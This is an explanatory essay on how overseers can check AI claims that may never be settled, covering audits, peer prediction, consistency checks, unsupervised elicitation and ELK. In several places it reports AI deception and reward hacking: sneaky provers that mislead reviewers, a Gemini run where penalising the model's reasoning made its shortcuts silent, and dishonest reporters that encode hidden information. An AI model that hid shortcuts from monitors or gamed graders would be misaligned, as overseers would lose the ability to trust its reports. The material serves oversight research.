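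One error in 300 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Getting it back to 1% takes a total of 473 checks, with no further errors.

Verifying high confidence therefore takes a lot of data. If a system says it is 99.9% sure, the overseer needs about 3,000 settled claims of that kind, all of them true, to support the figure. The Brier score hardly distinguishes 99% from 99.9%. An overseer deciding on something dangerous may care a great deal about this difference but will rarely have the data to verify it.

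The arithmetic also assumes that the claims are independent. If 300 claims all depend on one method of dating documents, and the method is sound, they will all be true. Checking them then tests the method thoroughly but gives little evidence of how often the system picks a bad one.

### Settled claims are a selected sample

The main objection to track records is that the claims that get settled differ from those that don't. They are usually easier to check, closer to what people already know, and about the near future. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims. The 300 that are easy to settle are all true, but 140 of the other 700 are false. The system's record is perfect, yet one in five of the claims that the overseer needs the record to judge is wrong. A human simulator, a model that outputs whatever the overseer would believe, would produce this pattern.

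Scoring only settled claims can also make a system look less accurate than it is. "Nobody can break this cipher" is settled as false if someone breaks the cipher, but no event can settle it as true. The settled claims of this kind are therefore all false, even if nearly all the ones the system made were true.

One reply is for the overseer to draw a random 30 of the 700 hard claims and settle them, however much work that takes. If 20% of the 700 were false, the chance of finding no error among the 30 would be about 0.1%. If all 30 turn out true, the error rate among the 700 is probably below 10%. This is a weaker result than the one for the easy claims, but it covers the hard claims, which are the ones in question.

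The overseer should draw the sample only after the system has stated its claims and confidence, or it could be careful only where it expects a check. It also can't quietly replace claims that prove impossible to settle. If 25 of the 30 turn out true and the other 5 remain open, up to 17% of the sample may be false. For some claims no budget is large enough, such as the claim that a particular random string has no shorter description. (The same random checks can carry penalties, which changes what the system has reason to say in the first place.)

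Another reply is to test the system on claims for which the overseer has a witness but keeps it hidden. Examples include planted faults and questions about the factors of a number that the overseer made by multiplying two primes. The system has to answer as it would for a claim that nobody can settle, but the overseer can score the answer immediately.

Old records can serve the same purpose. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes points in completed AI research and engineering tasks where an agent could have gone in different directions. The model under test has to pick the better direction before seeing the recorded outcome. An overseer could similarly ask a model about conjectures that mathematicians settled after its training cutoff.

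The hidden-witness claims may not resemble the real ones, because people can only plant the kinds of faults they can think of. A model may also recognise a test or have read the result somewhere. Randomly sampling real claims avoids the mismatch but takes more work, so it makes sense to run many hidden-witness tests and check whether their error rate agrees with the rate in a small random sample of real claims.

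### Confidence in unproved mathematics

Mathematical claims raise another difficulty. Under the usual rules of probability, anything that follows from the axioms has probability 1, so a perfectly consistent reasoner could never be 70% sure of a theorem. Real reasoners have limited time and are often only partly sure of a theorem.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which a share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true, and the share's price is the probability assigned to the claim. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

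For example, the market might price "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for each of a long series of digits that nobody has calculated yet. If one digit in ten turns out to be a 7, a trader who sells a share on each digit gains an average of 5 cents per share, and these profits would grow without limit as the digits are calculated. The prices therefore have to move towards 10 cents. Traders can also exploit contradictions between unsettled claims. If a share in a claim and a share in its negation together cost 90 cents, buying both guarantees a profit of 10 cents, whichever is true. Such trades can have some influence on the price of a claim even if nobody ever settles it.

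The guarantee holds only in the long run and puts no limit on how wrong the probability assigned to a particular claim can be today. Logical induction shows that reasonable confidence in unproved claims is possible in principle, but its probabilities take far too long to compute for an overseer to use them to check a system's stated confidence of 70%.

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu took a different approach in 2022. They wanted a procedure that takes informal arguments about a quantity and produces a best guess at its value, much as a proof checker takes a proof and produces a verdict. Its basic rule would be to treat two things as independent until an argument shows how they are related.

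Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, show how such an estimate develops. About one in ln n of the numbers near n is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs below a million. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to 12,500. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 9,370, and by 5 to 8,780. Including all the other primes gives 8,248, close to the true number of 8,169.

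None of these steps is a proof, and a new argument can move the estimate in either direction, whereas a correct proof stays correct. A dishonest system can therefore mislead an overseer by leaving arguments out. If it presents the argument about odd numbers but omits the one about 3, the overseer gets an estimate that is about 50% too high, even though every argument presented is sound. An overseer should therefore ask a second system for arguments that would change the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu described the properties they wanted but didn't have a general procedure with those properties.

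### Two expectations that failed in 2026

Human experts also hold confident beliefs about unproved mathematics, and AI systems learn these beliefs from what the experts write. Two of the best-known such beliefs in computer science turned out to be false in the autumn of 2026.

One concerned the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers. The obvious method takes about n³ steps, and by 2024 researchers had reduced this to about n^2.371. Many of them expected the true exponent to be 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions on this "boil down to a sense of how the world should be". In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4. Other researchers soon proved the bound independently, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026) gave an explicit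 algorithm. OpenAI followed in November with a proof that no method can do better. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that the formal version in the proof assistant Lean covers methods that only add, subtract and multiply, while the written proof also allows division. Someone who had been 90% sure of 2 would get a Brier penalty of 0.81.

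The other was the 3SUM hypothesis. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. Textbook methods take about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method reduces the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's Claude discovered the original version, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

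The evidence for the hypothesis had been decades of failed attempts and many reductions, which are proofs that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Many researchers regarded one of these problems, finding triangles in sparse networks, as "one of the most reliably hard problems" in the field. Because of the reductions, when Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, several other hypotheses failed at the same time. Anyone who had counted them as separate successes in a track record would have counted what was in effect one prediction many times.

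How much a failed attempt tells us also depends on who made it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other algebraic identities and failed. A long record of failures can become much less relevant when a new kind of searcher tries the problem. A model's confidence in such a hypothesis adds little to the experts' confidence, because the model probably got it from them.

The score also depends on how the claim is worded. "Nobody can reduce the exponent" was false, but "No method is much faster in practice" may still be true, since n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n² for a billion numbers. The overseer has to decide beforehand which of the two claims the system made.

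These cases don't show that experts are generally overconfident. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten unrelated conjectures should expect one of them to fail, and the failures attract the most attention. Measuring calibration would require listing the conjectures in advance and waiting for them to be settled.

OpenAI's mathematics also shows why different kinds of claims need separate records. Maier reports that in October the company withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. None of the three had a formal proof, so the withdrawals are evidence against the company's other unformalised results but provide very little evidence about those that Lean has verified.

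### Judging research that nobody can score

Some questions have hardly any settled record to learn from. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They recruited ten researchers, who scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

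The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The lowest score was about 41%, and Baig and colleagues found that no model except Fable 5 did clearly better or worse than chance. Even its 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% or more roughly half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

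Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has nothing to do with quality. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The human baseline isn't very reliable either. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences they held with strong confidence after talking to a colleague. Strong confidence before that discussion did not usefully predict whether others would agree.

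The 77% measures agreement among experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones succeed. A model could reach 77% by learning what these ten researchers like, including their shared mistakes. If an overseer used a proper scoring rule to score the model's stated confidence against their preferences, the rule would reward the model for predicting those preferences honestly, whether or not the researchers were right.

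## Training and rewarding systems on claims that may never be settled

A proper scoring rule works only if someone eventually finds out whether each claim was true, and for many claims nobody ever does. Developers who train a system on such claims still have to reward something, and the system learns to produce whatever earns the reward.

The system with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and no witnesses shows how much the choice matters. It gets 95 of its 100 grounded answers right and guesses on the other 900 questions.

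An overseer who rewards only witnesses gives this system no reason to answer. If the overseer also accepts written arguments as witnesses, the system can earn points by inventing them. If the reviewer accepts one invented argument in 20, attaching one to each of the 1,000 answers earns 50 points.

Even when witnesses exist, this rule leaves many correct answers unrewarded. The small model that learned to prove greatest common divisors was rewarded for accepted proofs, and this rule would have given no reward for about a fifth of its correct answers.

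Rewarding a system for the overseer's approval gives it a reason to be persuasive on every claim, but to be right only where the overseer can tell. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate. The mathematics experiment with Gemini models had the same result when the judge had no critic to help it.

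### Random audits with a penalty

An overseer who can settle a few claims, at some expense, can pay 1 point for every claim and take points away when an audit shows that a claim is false. Let p be the system's real confidence in a claim, a the share of claims that the overseer audits, and L the penalty. The claim loses its point and costs L only if it is false and the overseer happens to audit it, so the system expects

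1 − (1 − p) × a × (1 + L).

If the overseer wants the system to make only claims it is at least 90% sure of, the average score for a claim has to be zero at p = 0.9. With every claim audited, the penalty L is 9, the same as in the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues. With 5% audited, 0.1 × 0.05 × (1 + L) has to equal 1, so L is 199. A penalty of 9 would be useless at that audit rate, because even a claim the system knew to be false would earn 0.5 points on average.

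The table compares the three rules for the system with 1,000 questions, assuming the overseer believes 60% of plain claims and 80% of claims that come with an invented argument.

| What the system does | Pay for accepted witnesses | Pay for approval | Pay 1 point, audit 5%, penalty 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives only the 100 grounded answers | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Answers everything plainly | 0 | 600 | −3,550 |
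| Answers everything with invented arguments | 50 | 800 | −3,550 |

Only the audit rule makes the second row the best choice. Under that rule, the system gets no extra reward for being persuasive, as long as the audit settles the claim and the system can't predict which claims the overseer will audit.

Rare penalties are hard to learn from, even when the average reward is right. When the system is 80% sure of a claim, it should learn not to make it, since the expected reward is −1. But on average only one in 100 such claims is penalized, and the other 99 earn a point each. A training batch of 64 of these claims has a 53% chance of containing no penalty, and training on that batch pushes the system to make more of them. It takes about 1,600 claims before the average reward is typically two standard errors below zero. If the overseer audited every claim and deducted 9 points for each false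 one, 64 claims would be enough.

Many training methods also clip extreme rewards to keep learning stable. If the software clips a reward of −199 to −10, every claim again has a positive expected reward, and the system gets the most reward by claiming everything.

In training, the overseer can easily avoid this by leaving out unaudited claims, giving 1 point for each audited claim that is true and deducting 9 for each that is false. Every claim's expected reward is then one twentieth of what it was, so the threshold stays at 90%, and no single result is enormous. This doesn't save many audits, though, because nearly all the information comes from the audits, however the overseer distributes the points. The original rule needs about 79 audits to produce those 1,600 rewards, and this one needs 64.

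### When the audit can't settle the claim

Audits of hard claims will often end without a verdict, and the overseer has to decide in advance what that is worth.

If an unsettled claim keeps its point, the system does best by making claims that nobody can settle, since these earn a point whether or not they are true. If the overseer treats unsettled claims as false, a claim that nobody can settle has an expected reward of −9, even when the system is practically certain of it. The system would then never report, for example, that a particular random string has no description much shorter than itself, although it would almost always be right.

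The third option is to cancel the audit and leave the claim out of training. This is probably the least harmful, because it rewards neither vagueness nor silence. But the system then gets no direct training on unsettled claims, and the overseer has to hope that honesty learned on settled claims carries over to them.

Partial audit failures also do damage. Suppose audits reliably confirm true claims but catch only one false claim in five because the errors are well hidden. With a penalty of 199, the system now breaks even at 50% confidence. The overseer could plant errors to measure the detection rate, then raise the penalty to 999. That would restore the threshold but make the rare-penalty problem five times worse. If auditors also wrongly reject 10% of true claims, then even with a penalty of 199, a system that is completely certain of a claim can expect no reward for making it.

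### Scoring answers against another system's answers

If no audit is possible, an overseer can still compare the answers of several systems. But rewarding systems simply for agreeing would give full reward to two systems that always say "true".

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT published a better rule, the Bayesian truth serum, for surveys where nobody can check the replies. Each person gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of a panel call a contract unclear and everyone had predicted 20%, "unclear" earns ln(30/20) = 0.41 and "clear" earns ln(70/80) = −0.13. People who hold a view tend to take it as evidence that others hold it too, so each expects their view to be more common than the group predicts. Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a large group with the same background beliefs, it is therefore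 best to answer honestly if the others do.

These methods are called peer prediction. A simple version, for many similar yes-or-no questions, scores two systems by how often they agree on the same question, minus how often one system's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. The subtraction removes agreement that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose the correct answer is yes for half the questions, and two systems are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on the same question 68% of the time (both right 64%, both wrong 4%). Their answers to different questions match 50% of the time, so they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

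| Two systems that | Agree on the same question | Agree on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| always say "true" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| toss separate coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| are independent and each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| are always right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| follow the same irrelevant feature, present in half the questions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rule does reward effort. If one of the 80% systems improves to 90%, the score rises from 0.18 to 0.24, and if it starts guessing, the score falls to 0. But as the last two rows show, two copies of a model that answer "true" whenever a statement contains a number get the same score as two that always answer correctly. Neither copy would gain by switching to the truth on its own, because the score would drop to 0.

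Telling the truth is also not the best response to a peer whose mistakes are predictable. A system that is always right scores 0.3 against a peer that is right 80% of the time. If the system can predict the peer's answers exactly, including the mistakes, it scores 0.5 by repeating them. If the peer is a human reviewer, this rule would train the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues warned about.

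*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models that write free-form answers. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one system's answer before and after seeing another system's answer. The system that gave the other answer is rewarded by the change in log probability. If its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, its reward is ln(2.5) = 0.92, and if its answer lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, its reward is −0.69.

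When all the models share the same background beliefs, honest answers provably form an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by changing its strategy alone, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. When background beliefs differ, a similar but approximate result holds if the pool of models is large and representative.

In the main experiment, researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made them less accurate. They then trained the models on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. Training with rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge that simply rated the answers restored less.

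The difference was also large when the scores were used to tell honest models from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times as large as the expert. Peer prediction took roughly two to three times as much computing as using a judge.

This is encouraging for overseers who are weaker than the systems they oversee, but some of the test conditions were favourable. The deceptive models lied because prompts or training told them to, and they had not agreed to tell the same lie. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover a model that deceives alone, and they leave collusion as an open problem. Copies of one model might not need to collude, since they could all follow the same irrelevant feature without communicating. The precautions against reviewers who make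 the same mistakes apply here too.

### Checking a system's claims against each other

A single system's claims can also contradict one another, and an overseer can detect this without knowing which claim is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules that any set of probabilities should obey. For example, if a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of being nominated and a 40% chance of winning the election if nominated, it must give a 20% chance that both happen.

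How inconsistent a forecaster's predictions are can be measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them, much as traders exploit contradictions in logical induction.

With forecasters built on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores. On some checks, including the one about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. This matters for long-range questions, because the overseer can run the checks today. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. (They left out forecasters that did worse than always saying 50%, so the correlation describes forecasters with at least some skill.)

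The researchers then tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Their program asked it related questions and adjusted its answers until nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks the program had used, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. So consistency was a useful sign of skill but a poor target to optimize. An overseer who wants to keep using consistency as a test should hold back some of the checks and never reward the system for passing them.

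A coherent set of false claims passes a consistency check because the check only tests how claims relate to each other. Suppose a system puts ten undated letters in order by saying which letter came first in each of the 45 pairs. There are about 35 trillion possible sets of answers, and only 3,628,800 of them are free of contradictions, one for each possible order. A consistency check will therefore catch almost any set of careless answers. But the exact reverse of the true order is also free of contradictions, even though all 45 claims are false. The check catches scattered errors but misses errors that all follow from one wrong assumption, so pressure to be consistent gives a system an incentive to make the second kind.

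### Training a model on its own most coherent answers

A language model's predictions can narrow down the coherent possibilities further than the rules of logic alone. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used this to train models without access to correct answers. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others.

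One example in the paper has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets follow a single idea, either that honest conduct is more harmless or that dishonest conduct is. The pretrained model assigns the first idea a higher probability, so the labels that follow it get the highest score.

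For thousands of claims, trying every combination would take far too long. The program starts with about eight random labels and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a claim and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the existing labels.
2. It resolves any contradictions this creates, which can mean changing older labels.
3. It keeps the change if the overall score improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

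Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the labels it had produced and compared the result with training on labels from outside.

| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Separating true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from one person each) |
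| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The last task is the most relevant to claims that people can't check. Human annotators got only about 60% right, so the method drew out an ability that their feedback could not have taught. The method also worked on a larger scale, when Anthropic used its labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored the assistants, so the comparison shows quality only as measured by that model.

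The method can find only ideas that the model already has. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. It can also fail by giving every claim the same label. This almost always happened on the task about helpful replies unless the researchers enforced the rule that two replies can't each be better than the other.

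*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both the successes and the failures. It treats coherence as a preference for answers that are simple to describe given what the model learned in pretraining, and proves that this preference helps when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the data well. Under this definition, a falsehood that fits well with everything the model has read is also coherent. The 90.9% on common misconceptions shows that a model can often tell a popular error from the truth, but people have publicly corrected most of those errors. Until October 2026, the belief that the matrix multiplication exponent is 2 fitted what experts had written, and no search for coherence would have singled it out as wrong.

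Canavan and colleagues built harder tests for methods of this type. They tested methods that read answers from a model's internal states, as well as a simpler relative of Wen and colleagues' procedure that needs much less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They did not run the full procedure. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5.

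Another test used prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted the statements by whether they were left-wing or right-wing. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to their labels for statements of political values, which have no factual answer, as to those for mathematics. This is the failure in the last row of the peer prediction table. Labels based on the most prominent feature in the model will agree with each other, but that feature may not be truth.

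Overseers might do better by training on easy claims with known answers. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were harmless. The only method with an AUROC above 0.75 ignored those examples and learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Honesty learned on easy claims can carry over surprisingly far, but overseers can't count on it, and nobody would notice if it failed on claims that can't be settled.

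### What it costs to demand readable support

An overseer can reward reasons that are easy to check instead of a complete witness. Training a model only to get the right answer tends to make its written solutions harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this with a game between a large model and a small one. The small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model earned rewards for solutions that the small model accepted, correct ones when it played a "helpful" prover and wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" prover.

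During training, the small model became harder to fool. Human reviewers with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training had produced a system that was better at misleading them.

The two provers differed only because the correct answers determined what each was rewarded for. Without those answers, a developer can reward only acceptance, so both provers get the same training. The game can therefore at most teach a habit of clear writing on settled questions, which may or may not carry over to claims that may never be settled. Demanding readable reasons also pressures a system to invent them when it has none. For example, a system that recognises northern Portugal without knowing how will learn to cite the soil, whether or not it relied on the soil.

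Pressure on a model's private reasoning can do more harm than pressure on the solution it presents. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

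*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to cheating appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the solutions that usually go with cheating became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

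It was one small run that did not feed into any released model. But in a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same could easily happen with unwitnessed claims. When a model writes "I have no evidence for this, but it is probably true" in its reasoning, the overseer learns something that would otherwise take an audit to discover. If a grader penalizes such remarks, the model will make fewer of them, but probably not fewer unsupported claims. It is safer to grade the final claim and its stated confidence without showing the grader the reasoning.

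Google could identify the effect because it had a second run to compare. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a more general method, which measures how much each training pressure contributes to a trait becoming more common. Developers could apply it to traits such as bluffing or withholding unsupported answers to find out what a reward rule teaches before they use that rule on claims nobody can check.

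## Auditing for knowledge that a system holds and does not state

A system may end up leaving some of its knowledge unstated or claiming more than it knows, whatever rewards its developers choose, and an overseer can test for both.

An overseer can test whether a system knows more than it says by taking 100 questions that the system answered with "I don't know" and making it choose among four possible answers to each, listed in random order. A system with no relevant knowledge would get about 25 right. A score of 60 shows that the system knew more than it had said. So does a score of 5, because pure guessing would do that badly less than once in a million tests. To avoid the right answers so consistently, the system has to recognise them. Psychologists use the same kind of test to detect people who fake memory loss. A score near 25 proves less, since a system hiding its knowledge could choose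 at random.

An overseer can test whether a system claims more than it knows by asking it who makes each of 200 products, a mix of 100 real ones and 100 invented ones, such as a "Corvane T40 bus". An invented product has no manufacturer, so any answer that names one is false. If the system names a company for 70 of the invented products, as confidently as for the real ones, its confidence on such questions doesn't show whether it knows the answer. If it does so for only 3, that is some evidence that it holds back when it doesn't know, although it may just have learned to spot odd names.

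These tests work because the overseer already knows the answers. It is much harder to audit a system for facts that nobody else knows.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues designed their diamond example for this harder case. The diamond sits in a vault with a camera, robot arms and trapdoors. A model called the predictor works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program picks the sequence whose predicted result looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a burglar put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond, then take the real one. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor has to take the screen into account, but people looking at the picture see only a diamond.

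The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on scenes that people understand and reward it when its answers match the ones people give. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's state represents, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe.

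| Scene | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A burglar takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A burglar takes the diamond behind a screen | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training data contain only scenes like the first two, both reporters get a perfect score, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. If a scene like the third gets into the data unnoticed, people will label it "yes", and training will penalise the honest reporter.

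### Replies and counterexamples

The developers could stage thefts and have a colleague who knows about the screen label the scenes. The colleague labels the third scene correctly, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer loses points. But the reporter can learn to imitate the colleague instead, and it will then fail on any trick the colleague doesn't know. Using AI to teach the colleague about more tricks postpones this problem, and could take more computation than training the predictor did.

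Developers could also try to favour honest reporters by penalising those that are complicated or slow. This works only if reading the predictor's state is easier than imitating a person, which sounds plausible but may not be true of a very powerful predictor.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation behind the problem, offered prizes for better ideas. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. It also described a counterexample for each of the main approaches, including these:

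- **Penalise sudden changes of answer.** Suppose a burglar puts up the screen in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator's answer suddenly changes from "no" to "yes", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. The translator's answer stays the same. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change to the state and a large change to what it represents. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too.
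- **Reward answers that help another AI.** The second AI might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. A dishonest reporter can help by passing information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't check.
- **Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter uses.** In some scenes, working out what a person will believe takes less of the state than working out what happened.

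ARC rejects a proposal if it can describe one plausible predictor for which the proposal fails. This is a sensible standard for a method that has to work on systems nobody understands, but a rejection doesn't show that the proposal would fail on today's models.

Some replies question the problem itself. *core assumptions of elk* argues that if the predictor lacks our concept of a diamond, there might be no natural difference between a translator and a simulator. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that tampers with every sensor so that it shows what it would have recorded if nobody had done anything. If the diamond stays in place, an honest reporter still answers "yes" when asked whether it is there, although the overseer can no longer see what happens. So even with an honest reporter, the overseer has to think of asking whether the sensors work.

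The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since tried to do without the reporter. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an approach that looks for unusual causes behind a prediction. It aims to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay. If a screen produces the same picture as on a quiet night, the predictor should reach that picture by a different calculation. An alarm based on this difference wouldn't show the overseer what had happened, and something new but harmless could also set it off.

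As of December 2026, no known training method guarantees a direct translator. Researchers have made more progress on measuring how much knowledge real models leave unstated.

### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, in which a classifier found 40% more knowledge in three models than their outputs revealed, used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidate answers received these scores:

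| Candidate | Probability of giving this answer | Probability of "true" when asked about it | Score from internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs with the right answer ahead | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

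Gemma usually answered "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. Yet the classifier ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones.

The classifier still gave "Volvo Buses" a score below 0.5. An auditor who used it to sort single statements into true and false at that cut-off would have rejected all six and missed the knowledge shown by the order of the scores. The opposite mistake is also possible, as Gekhman and colleagues point out. A model can register that "BMW" is doubtful without knowing the right answer, so success at spotting false statements doesn't prove that it knows the facts.

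The gap was smallest for Llama, largely because asking Llama whether a candidate answer was true worked well. An overseer who can't look inside a model can therefore recover some unstated knowledge by asking it to judge candidate answers, as in the test with four options.

The finding that models never produced some answers they ranked first also holds under a stricter count. For this count, Gekhman and colleagues required that no right answer appear in 1,000 samples and that the model give the reference answer a probability below 1%. The share of such questions was 7.2%, compared with 9% in their headline figure.

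These answers are hard to use. On average, the models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time, and letting the classifier choose among 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the samples by hand, accuracy rose to 32.0%. A classifier can only choose among the answers it is given, so the overseer needs candidates from somewhere else, such as a second model or a database.

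The study covers simple facts and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap may be larger or smaller in current systems.

### Recognising a flaw without naming it

A similar gap appears when models assess work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary contained a flaw, and to describe the flaw. In one example, a story about a modest king ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. Anyone can check that critique against the last line of the story, but the bare judgement "this summary is flawed" gives no specific error to check.

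The same model learned all three tasks, so if it judged better than it criticised, the reason could not be a difference in what separate models had learned. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not, and larger models generally wrote better critiques. But as models grew, their ability to name flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to recognise them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

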